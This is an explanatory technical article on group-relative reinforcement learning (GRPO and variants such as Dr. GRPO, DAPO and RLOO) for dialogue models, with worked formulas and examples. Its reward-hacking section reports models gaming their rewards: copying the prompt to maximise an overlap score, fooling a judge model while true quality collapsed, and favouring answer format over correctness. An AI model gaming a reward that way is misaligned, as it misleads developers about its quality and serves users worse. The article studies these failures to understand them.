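# Group-relative reinforcement learning for dialogue models: how it shapes responses and where its rewards mislead

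## Training a dialogue model with a reward

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a method of fine-tuning a dialogue model, a language model that writes the next response in a conversation. The model writes several responses to the same conversation, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to train a model on mathematics problems, where the developers have the right answers in advance. Conversation has no such answers, so developers need another source for the scores, and all the available sources are imperfect.

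### From imitation to reward

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the cycle repeats until the program draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a conversation $x$ is therefore a product,

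$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning name for whatever chooses actions. Here the policy is the dialogue model under training, and the whole response usually counts as one action. Because the draws are random, the same conversation gives different responses on different runs.

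Developers start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates this by giving the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

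Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format. Trainers collect example conversations, and training raises the probability of each token in the example responses, given the tokens before it. The user's messages serve only as context, so training teaches the model to write only the replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

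Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests one practice run, a couple of points to remember and some rest. Both replies are fluent and give much the same advice, but their manner differs. To teach the second manner by imitation, someone has to write examples of it for all sorts of situations. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to judge which reply is better. It also trains on the model's own responses, so a bad habit that appears in a sample can receive a low score and become less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent way to penalise bad responses.

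Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time, but that figure reflects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An experiment outside dialogue, reported by Lambert, compares the two methods separately. Chu and colleagues trained models to follow a route through city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. However, each step along a route is either right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit survives when the reward itself is doubtful.

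### The policy gradient

The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that training tries to increase, on average, over the responses the policy produces. Calculus does not apply to it directly: the score may come from a person, and nobody can differentiate a person's opinion with respect to $\theta$. The way round this is to differentiate the probabilities instead. For one conversation the average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is the average of $r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and a program can estimate that average from a handful of samples. In the form that most methods build on, the policy gradient is

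$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x).$$

Here $b(x)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for this conversation, and $A$ is the advantage, how much better the response scored than expected. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a step that scales with the size of the advantage.

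Suppose three replies to the panicking presenter score 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. Without a baseline, all three scores are positive, so each sample pushes up the probability of its own reply, even the worst. Averaged over many samples, the higher-scoring replies still gain probability at the expense of the lower-scoring ones, because probabilities sum to one, but with only a few samples training is noisy. With a baseline of 7, the advantages become −2, 0 and +2, so the first sample discourages its reply, the second has no effect and the third encourages its reply. Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response it is correcting. The expected value of $b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $b(x)$ times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one.

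Suppose the policy samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2. The gradient raises that token's raw score, which the model turns into a probability, in proportion to $0.8A$, where $A$ is the advantage. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to $A$ times that token's probability. If the advantage is negative, these directions reverse. GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a reply opens with a stock phrase of sympathy and then asks exactly the right question, the phrase gets as much credit as the question. Only comparison with other samples, some with the phrase and some without it, can separate the two.

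### The reference model and the KL penalty

A policy that pursues the reward alone can end up a long way from where it began. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and a surfeit of special characters among the signs of training gone off the rails. The usual safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model, most often as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from that copy:

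$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. One can solve for the policy that this objective favours:

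$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-scored one. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000 times as likely. With a weak penalty, a small difference in score can nearly eliminate a response, whether or not that difference reflects a real difference in quality.

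The KL divergence from the starting model also roughly indicates how much performance the model loses on earlier tasks. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this loss closely tracked the divergence ($R^2 = 0.96$), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on the new task.

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. It slows training and limits how much the policy can learn, and several recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) warns that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge model, as it normally does in dialogue. The paper proposes penalising large gradients instead, which did better than a KL penalty in its experiments.

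### Reward hacking

The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. The reward used in training is a proxy, a number the developers can compute. It stands in for the true reward, which is what they care about but usually cannot compute.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives training nothing to learn from. The theorem guarantees that some harmful route to a higher score exists, but training may not find it, so the practical question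 is how easily it does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a definition closer to practice, in which the proxy tracks the true reward reasonably well on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimisation then breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start. This is narrower than the everyday sense of reward hacking, because it excludes a dialogue model that becomes long-winded without becoming less useful.

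*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trains a small model to play a patient with a substance use disorder in conversation with a counsellor. One part of the reward encourages the model to attend to certain passages in its prompt, including the counsellor's question. When trained with that part alone, the model copied the prompt word for word. It scored very high on overlap with the prompt, but the dialogue was useless as an imitation of a patient.

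### Tasks with and without an answer key

Mathematics is easy to reward because a program can compare the model's final number with the known answer, however persuasive the working is. But the rule usually also rewards putting the answer in the required format, and Ackermann and colleagues found that training can focus on the format and neglect the mathematics. Replacing the rule with a language model makes the problem worse. In one of their runs, a small judge model marked grade-school problems with access to the correct answers, and the policy still learned to get high marks from it while the true reward collapsed.

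*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) compares two replies to a user who wishes the world would blow up tomorrow. A model trained with ordinary GRPO jokes about the user's imagination and offers to watch the fireworks together. A model trained with the paper's own variant calls the remark heartbreaking and asks what happened. The user responds to the joke by saying that life no longer feels worth living, and to the question by complaining about a week of overtime. The example comes from the paper's demonstration of its variant, so it proves little about which method is better, though most people would probably prefer the question. But somebody who is only fed up with work might welcome the joke, while somebody in danger needs the question. Nobody can tell from the opening message which of them is writing, so no program can look up the right reply.

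Developers have four substitutes for the missing answer key. The most established is a reward model, a network trained on ratings or comparisons to predict how good a response is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), best known for mathematical reasoning, used two reward models for general conversation: one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and one for safety, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The second substitute is a judge model, a language model that scores responses against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The judge in *SocialRL* (2026) writes new criteria for every turn of the conversation and marks each as pass or fail.

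The other two rewards depend on how the listener reacts. The listener can be a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the human side. *RLVER* (2025) trained empathetic dialogue models on emotion scores from simulated users. Developers can also use the reactions of real users. Lambert mentions people who ask for a new response, close the tab or write something angry, and warns that a reward built from such signals may make training less stable. All four rewards rely on indirect measures, such as a rater's preference, a list of criteria, a simulated mood or a click, and none measures whether the person is better off the next day.

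### From PPO to GRPO

Learning from human preferences took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between stretches of play. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues combined a reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, typically about as large as the policy. OpenAI then said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. In 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves a great deal of memory by replacing the second network with a baseline, the average score of a group of responses. In July 2025 *RLVER* compared the two methods on empathetic dialogue and found more balanced, stable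 gains with GRPO and higher peaks in particular skills with PPO. By September 2026 *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* had used GRPO with six responses at each point in a conversation, scoring all six with a single rubric written for that point.

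## How the group-relative update works

A GRPO step begins with a batch of conversations. For each conversation $x$, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and the scoring procedure gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The training program turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

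The program then updates the policy, and the new version generates the responses for the next step. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, notes that generating responses takes most of the time because it is the only stage that produces text one token at a time.

Suppose a user says they have just failed their driving test for the third time. The policy writes four replies, and a reward model scores each one between 0 and 1.

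| | Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. What did the examiner mark you down for? | 0.62 | +0.80 |
| B | I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. Was it the same problem as last time? | 0.60 | +0.57 |
| C | Ugh, third time. Do you want to go through what happened, or just complain for a bit? | 0.58 | +0.34 |
| D | You should practise more before you book another test. | 0.40 | −1.71 |

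The mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.088, so reply A's advantage is 0.07 divided by 0.088. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation. That would shrink all four advantages by about 13% and change nothing else.)

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so some replies get positive advantages and others get negative ones. The exception is when all the scores tie, in which case the group has no effect. If all four replies had been bad, the update would still have made the least bad one more likely. But subtracting the group's mean also adjusts for the difficulty of the conversation. Replies to a bereaved user may all score lower than replies to somebody who wants a recipe, and the subtraction removes that difference.

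### The full objective

The policy changes so as to increase

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

where

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad k_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1.$$

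The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over conversations and the groups of responses that the policy generates for them. Response $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. The policy that generated the responses is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much a token's probability has changed since then. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how much it can change before the clip takes effect. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $k_{i,t}$ estimates that drift at a single token.

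At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}A_i$ is $A_i$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the ordinary policy gradient. The clip matters only if the program makes several updates from the same responses. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a winning reply stops contributing once its probability is 20% above its old value, and a token in a losing reply stops once it is 20% below. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so a token in a winning reply that has become less likely still gets the full correction.

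How often the clip takes effect depends on the training setup. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch of samples, so the clip never took effect in their run. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes sixteen updates per batch. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues used PPO, which has the same clip, to train models on human preference data that included dialogue. The clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

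The drift estimate $k_{i,t}$ is zero when the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1, $k_{i,t}$ is about 0.19 when the policy gives it 0.2 and about 0.64 when the policy gives it 0.4. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, $k_{i,t}$ equals the KL divergence. PPO training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO subtracts it separately, so the advantages reflect only the scores. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$. They also describe an iterative version that replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limits drift within a round but not over the whole training run.

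### One advantage for every token

Every token in reply A has the same advantage, +0.80, so the apology gets as much credit as the question about the examiner.

The apology gains more than that, because replies A and B both open with it after the same message, and their effects on those words add up to +1.37 (0.80 + 0.57). The questions that follow differ, so each gets credit only from its own reply. (A and B are about the same length, so dividing by length makes little difference here.) A stock opening can therefore gain more from the update than either of the useful sentences after it, because more of the high-scoring replies contain it.

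This can happen even if the reward model doesn't give apologies higher scores. Reply C has no apology and scored only 0.02 less than B, a difference that could easily come from the questions. Over many groups the error tends to average out, because an opening that doesn't affect the score appears in low-scoring replies as often as in high-scoring ones. But the error only averages out while the policy still writes some replies without the opening. Once all the replies in a group begin with the same words, the advantages on those words sum to zero. If the replies are equally long, the update then neither strengthens the habit nor removes it.

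Scoring each part of a response separately would help. Shao and colleagues also tested a version in which a reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for the steps that end after it. The equivalent in dialogue would be a score for each sentence, but this is harder to define because the value of an apology, for example, may depend on what follows it.

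### Dividing by length

The factor $1/|y_i|$ gives each response the same total weight and spreads that weight over its tokens. Reply D has an advantage of −1.71. If D is 20 tokens long, each token gets −0.085. If D is 100 tokens long, each token gets −0.017, one fifth of the penalty for the same score. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) derives the general rule that when two responses have the same advantage, their gradients per token differ by the ratio of their lengths.

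Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as a bias. Short good responses get the strongest reinforcement per token, so the policy learns to be brief when it is right. It also learns to be long when it is wrong, because the penalty per token is weakest for long bad responses.

Whether training shortens or lengthens responses overall depends on which responses tend to earn higher rewards. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that high accuracy will shorten responses and low accuracy will lengthen them. It describes the effect as modest in ordinary GRPO, where the positive and negative contributions to each step roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. *Falcon Perception-HD*, which trains a model to find the objects in crowded images, reports that shorter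 outputs tended to earn higher rewards early in training, so the model learned to list fewer objects.

In mathematics, the penalties fade as the policy improves, because a group with only right answers has none to penalize. A dialogue policy with a learned reward keeps producing below-average replies however good it gets, so long-winded bad replies keep receiving a reduced penalty. The policy also learns much from the penalties. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using only the updates from its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest problems rose from 28.8% to 35.0%, compared with 36.4% when training used both right and wrong answers.

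Dividing by length also stops the credit for a shared opening from cancelling out. Suppose all four replies to the learner driver begin with the same apology, and the three winners are each 20 tokens long while the loser is 100. Each token of the apology gets +0.040, +0.028 and +0.017 from the winners and −0.017 from the loser, a total of +0.068. The scores provide no evidence about the apology, since every reply contained it, but the update still makes it more likely because the worst reply was longer than the others.

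### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation and called the resulting method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantages in the driving-test example become +0.07, +0.05, +0.03 and −0.15, and every token in the group has the same weight regardless of reply length. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to the groups with the least spread. In mathematics, those are questions where nearly all the sampled answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In dialogue, they are groups with nearly tied scores.

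To test the change, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

This controlled comparison is better evidence than the lengths Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards. That model's wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as its right ones both before reinforcement learning (averaging 1,039 and 621 characters) and after it (8,206 and 4,965), so the gap after training is not clear evidence of the predicted bias. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that harder questions need longer answers.

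The problem also occurs in PPO. They checked five popular open-source implementations, and all five divided by response length, although the PPO objective as they write it has no such term.

### DAPO

*DAPO* keeps the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in the group, instead of averaging within each response first. Each token then has weight $1/\sum_j |y_j|$, so a pattern of words carries the same weight in a long response as in a short one. *DAPO* argues that the original average weakens learning from good long solutions and fails to suppress the gibberish and repetition that often fill very long bad ones. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses the same average as *DAPO* for a model that switches between brief and extended reasoning, because GRPO's default would have weakened learning from the extended answers.

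Averaging over tokens also has a drawback. With three winners of 20 tokens each and a loser of 100, GRPO gives the loser as much total weight as the winners combined. Averaging over tokens gives the loser five times the winners' combined weight, so the step mostly makes the losing response less likely. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither average fully satisfactory.

*DAPO* makes several other changes:

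- It raises the upper limit of the clip from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could only reach 0.012 before its gradient stopped, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit at all. In dialogue, the rare token might begin an unusual but apt question and the common one a stock apology.
- It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and samples more questions until the batch is full.
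- It first ignores responses that run past the maximum length, then adds a penalty that grows as a response nears that maximum.
- It drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. That argument does not carry over to a dialogue model with a learned reward, where the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

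Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024. Adding the changes one after another raised the score to 36 (ignoring overlong responses), 38 (the higher clip), 41 (the length penalty), 42 (token averaging) and 50 (discarding unanimous groups). The individual gains depend on the order, but the largest came from discarding unanimous groups, which is rarely necessary in dialogue. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets, only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers. They point out that a reward model produces continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. A judge model that marks replies from 1 to 5 would reintroduce ties.

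### RLOO and learned weights

GRPO's baseline is not quite independent of the response it is correcting, since each response's own score is part of the group's mean. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

The other three replies' rewards average 0.527, so RLOO gives reply A an advantage of 0.093, four thirds of the 0.07 that Dr. GRPO gives it. This ratio is the same for every reply in the group, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it. Liu and colleagues use this identity to show that Dr. GRPO and RLOO estimate the same advantages up to a constant factor. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the RLOO estimator as unbiased and notes that it needs less memory than PPO. RLOO treats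 the whole response as one action, and Ahmadian and colleagues use it without clipping and include the KL penalty in the reward.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, let training choose how much length should count. They take DAPO's average over tokens and multiply each response's share by a weight $f_i$:

$$h_i = 1 + c\,\frac{|y_i| - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad f_i = G\,\frac{\exp(h_i^{\lambda})}{\sum_j \exp(h_j^{\lambda})},$$

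where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group and $c$ is a small constant, 1/9 in their experiments. When $\lambda$ is zero, all the weights are equal. A positive $\lambda$ favours long responses and a negative one favours short responses. Training starts $\lambda$ at zero and adjusts it along with the model's parameters.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, the learned weights beat GRPO by an average of 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points for models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. GRPO and the token average were within 0.6 points of each other at every size, so choosing between them made little difference to accuracy. The learned weights look riskier for dialogue, though Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics. The same objective trains $\lambda$ and the policy, so $\lambda$ tends to grow when longer responses have higher advantages. If a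 reward model overrates long replies, training would probably raise $\lambda$ and favour those replies too.

| Method | Baseline | Divides by standard deviation | Weight of each token in response $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group mean | yes | $1/(G\,\lvert y_i\rvert)$ |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | no | the same constant for all |
| DAPO | group mean | yes | $1/\sum_j \lvert y_j\rvert$ |
| RLOO | mean of the other responses | no | $1/G$ |
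| λ-GRPO | group mean | yes | $f_i/\sum_j \lvert y_j\rvert$ |

### PPO and its value network

PPO's second network, called a value network, predicts the final reward from the conversation and the response so far. Its prediction can change with every token, so PPO can give different parts of a reply different advantages. Suppose the network predicts 0.55 before reply A begins, still 0.55 after the apology, and 0.62 after the question about the examiner. PPO can then credit the rise of 0.07 to the question. GRPO can't credit the parts separately from a single score.

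In practice the network must learn all these intermediate values from one score at the end of each response, and Shao and colleagues cited this difficulty as a reason to drop the network. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much the predicted values help by varying how far PPO relied on them rather than on the reward the response actually received. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a collection of human preferences between assistant replies. Performance fell steadily as PPO relied more on the predictions, so its theoretical advantage in assigning credit did not improve performance in this dialogue task.

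The value network also takes up a lot of memory. PPO may have to store it alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model, while GRPO needs only those other three. Verma, who works mostly with rule-based rewards and so has no reward model to store, says dropping the value network saves close to half of a run's memory.

### DPO and fixed pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$ to the same conversation. It does not sample responses during training.

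The method follows from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_\star \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the conversation. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same conversation, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of a separate reward model. Training minimises

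$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability that $y_+$ is the better response.

DPO assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the gradient raises the probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one. A stock apology at the start of the preferred response therefore becomes more likely along with the rest. If both responses open with the same apology, its effects on the update cancel exactly, unless the trainer uses a variant of DPO that divides by length.

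The larger difference is that DPO's pairs stay fixed as the policy changes, so if the policy develops a new behaviour halfway through training, the data may contain no pair that penalises it. However, DPO is simpler to run and needs no reward model that the policy could learn to exploit.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO, PPO and DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4 judged each model's replies against the replies that human raters had preferred in the dataset. For models built on Llama-7B, RLOO with four samples won 64.1% of the comparisons, DPO 61.9% and PPO 32.0%. With Pythia-6.9B as the base model, the figures were 43.7%, 39.0% and 29.2%, in the same order.

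Differences in reply length make these results harder to interpret. On Llama-7B, replies averaged 61 tokens for RLOO, 104 for DPO and 16.5 for PPO. RLOO did slightly better than DPO with much shorter replies. Judge models often favour longer replies, so length bias, if anything, worked against RLOO in that comparison. PPO's replies were so short that poor tuning may explain much of its deficit. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

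### A three-way comparison with a learned reward

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO and DPO for reducing social prejudice in a model's text. Like good conversation, this goal can't be checked against a set of correct answers. The study used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, because it had no earlier training on human preferences.

The training set had 20,999 prompts: 10,000 questions that probe for prejudice, most of them written by language models; 10,000 online comments cut off after eleven tokens; and 999 short scenarios with questions that have no determinable answer. PPO and GRPO used a small reward model that scores how biased a text is. The researchers trained it by having three commercial language models pick the most and least biased sentence in each of 9,000 sets of four, then converting the choices into scores between 0 and 1. DPO, in a variant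 with extra protection against overfitting, used a fixed pair of completions for each prompt. All three methods made three passes through the data with the same initial learning rate, and GRPO used groups of four completions per prompt.

| Test | Untrained | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD: toxicity of text about race, gender and religion (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
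| RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity of continued web text (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| BBQ: correct "cannot tell" answers to ambiguous questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA: questions about common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO's lead over both other methods was statistically significant on the first three tests. Reddy and colleagues attribute this lead to the group baseline. The error of PPO's value network fell only from 0.251 to 0.213, and the standard deviation of the reward during training averaged 0.143 with PPO and 0.067 with GRPO. They interpret the smaller spread as a sign of stability, but the spread would also shrink if the policy's responses became more alike.

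Larger groups also reduced toxicity. On BOLD, it was 0.0243 with groups of two, not far from DPO's figure. It fell to 0.0140 with groups of four and 0.0124 with groups of eight. A version of DPO that compares pairs of the policy's own fresh responses scored 0.0290, hardly better than the untrained model. Fresh samples were therefore not enough on their own, and comparing several at once seems to have helped. But larger groups also provide more scored responses for each prompt. GRPO had four and PPO had one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a better baseline from the effect of more data.

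Part of the lead over DPO also comes from the reward model. When Reddy and colleagues replaced it with an existing model trained on human annotations, GRPO scored 0.0219 on BOLD, almost the same as DPO's 0.0222. The training data for their own reward model also included sentences from BBQ, so BBQ is not an independent test.

A repeat on Llama 3.2, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, gave mixed results. GRPO again had the lowest toxicity on BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts. On BBQ, all three methods did worse than the untrained model, and GRPO dropped the most, from 48.7% to 47.2% on the researchers' combined score.

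The sample outputs also raise doubts about whether the GRPO model's answers stay relevant. The reward measured only bias, so it did not favor a relevant answer over a harmless change of subject. One prompt is an online comment claiming that there is a jihadist in the White House. The untrained model and the DPO and PPO versions all continue in a similar way, while the GRPO version remarks that it has a friend who used to be in the US Army. Another prompt asks the model to fill a blank with "he/she", and the GRPO version writes "the activist" instead. Reddy and colleagues regard both responses as desirable ways to get around a biased prompt, and they cite the steady TruthfulQA score as evidence that comprehension did not suffer.

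## What a reward model learns from human ratings

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a conversation $x$ and a reply $y$. They train the network on human judgements, then freeze it and use it to score the policy's replies. The raters never see those replies, so the scores depend on what the network learned from the replies they rated earlier.

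### Comparisons and ratings

Most training data consists of comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same conversation and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first reply. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice,

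$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

with $y_+$ (preferred), $y_-$ (rejected) and $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss.

Suppose a rater prefers the reply "Ugh, third time" to the advice to practise more, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.69, for a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other with a strength of one minus the probability, which is 0.31 for the correct ranking and 0.69 for the mistaken one.

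This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The extra 100 makes no difference to GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The loss gets smaller as a correct gap widens, from 0.049 at 3 points to 0.007 at 5, but never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

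Raters can also give each reply a mark, say from 1 to 5. Training then minimises the squared error $(r(x,y) - s)^2$, where $s$ is the mark. If the rater gives 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64, while a prediction of 3.8 gives 0.04. Unlike a comparison, marks can show that both replies were bad. But this method relies on raters using the scale in the same way, and one person's 3 may be another's 4.

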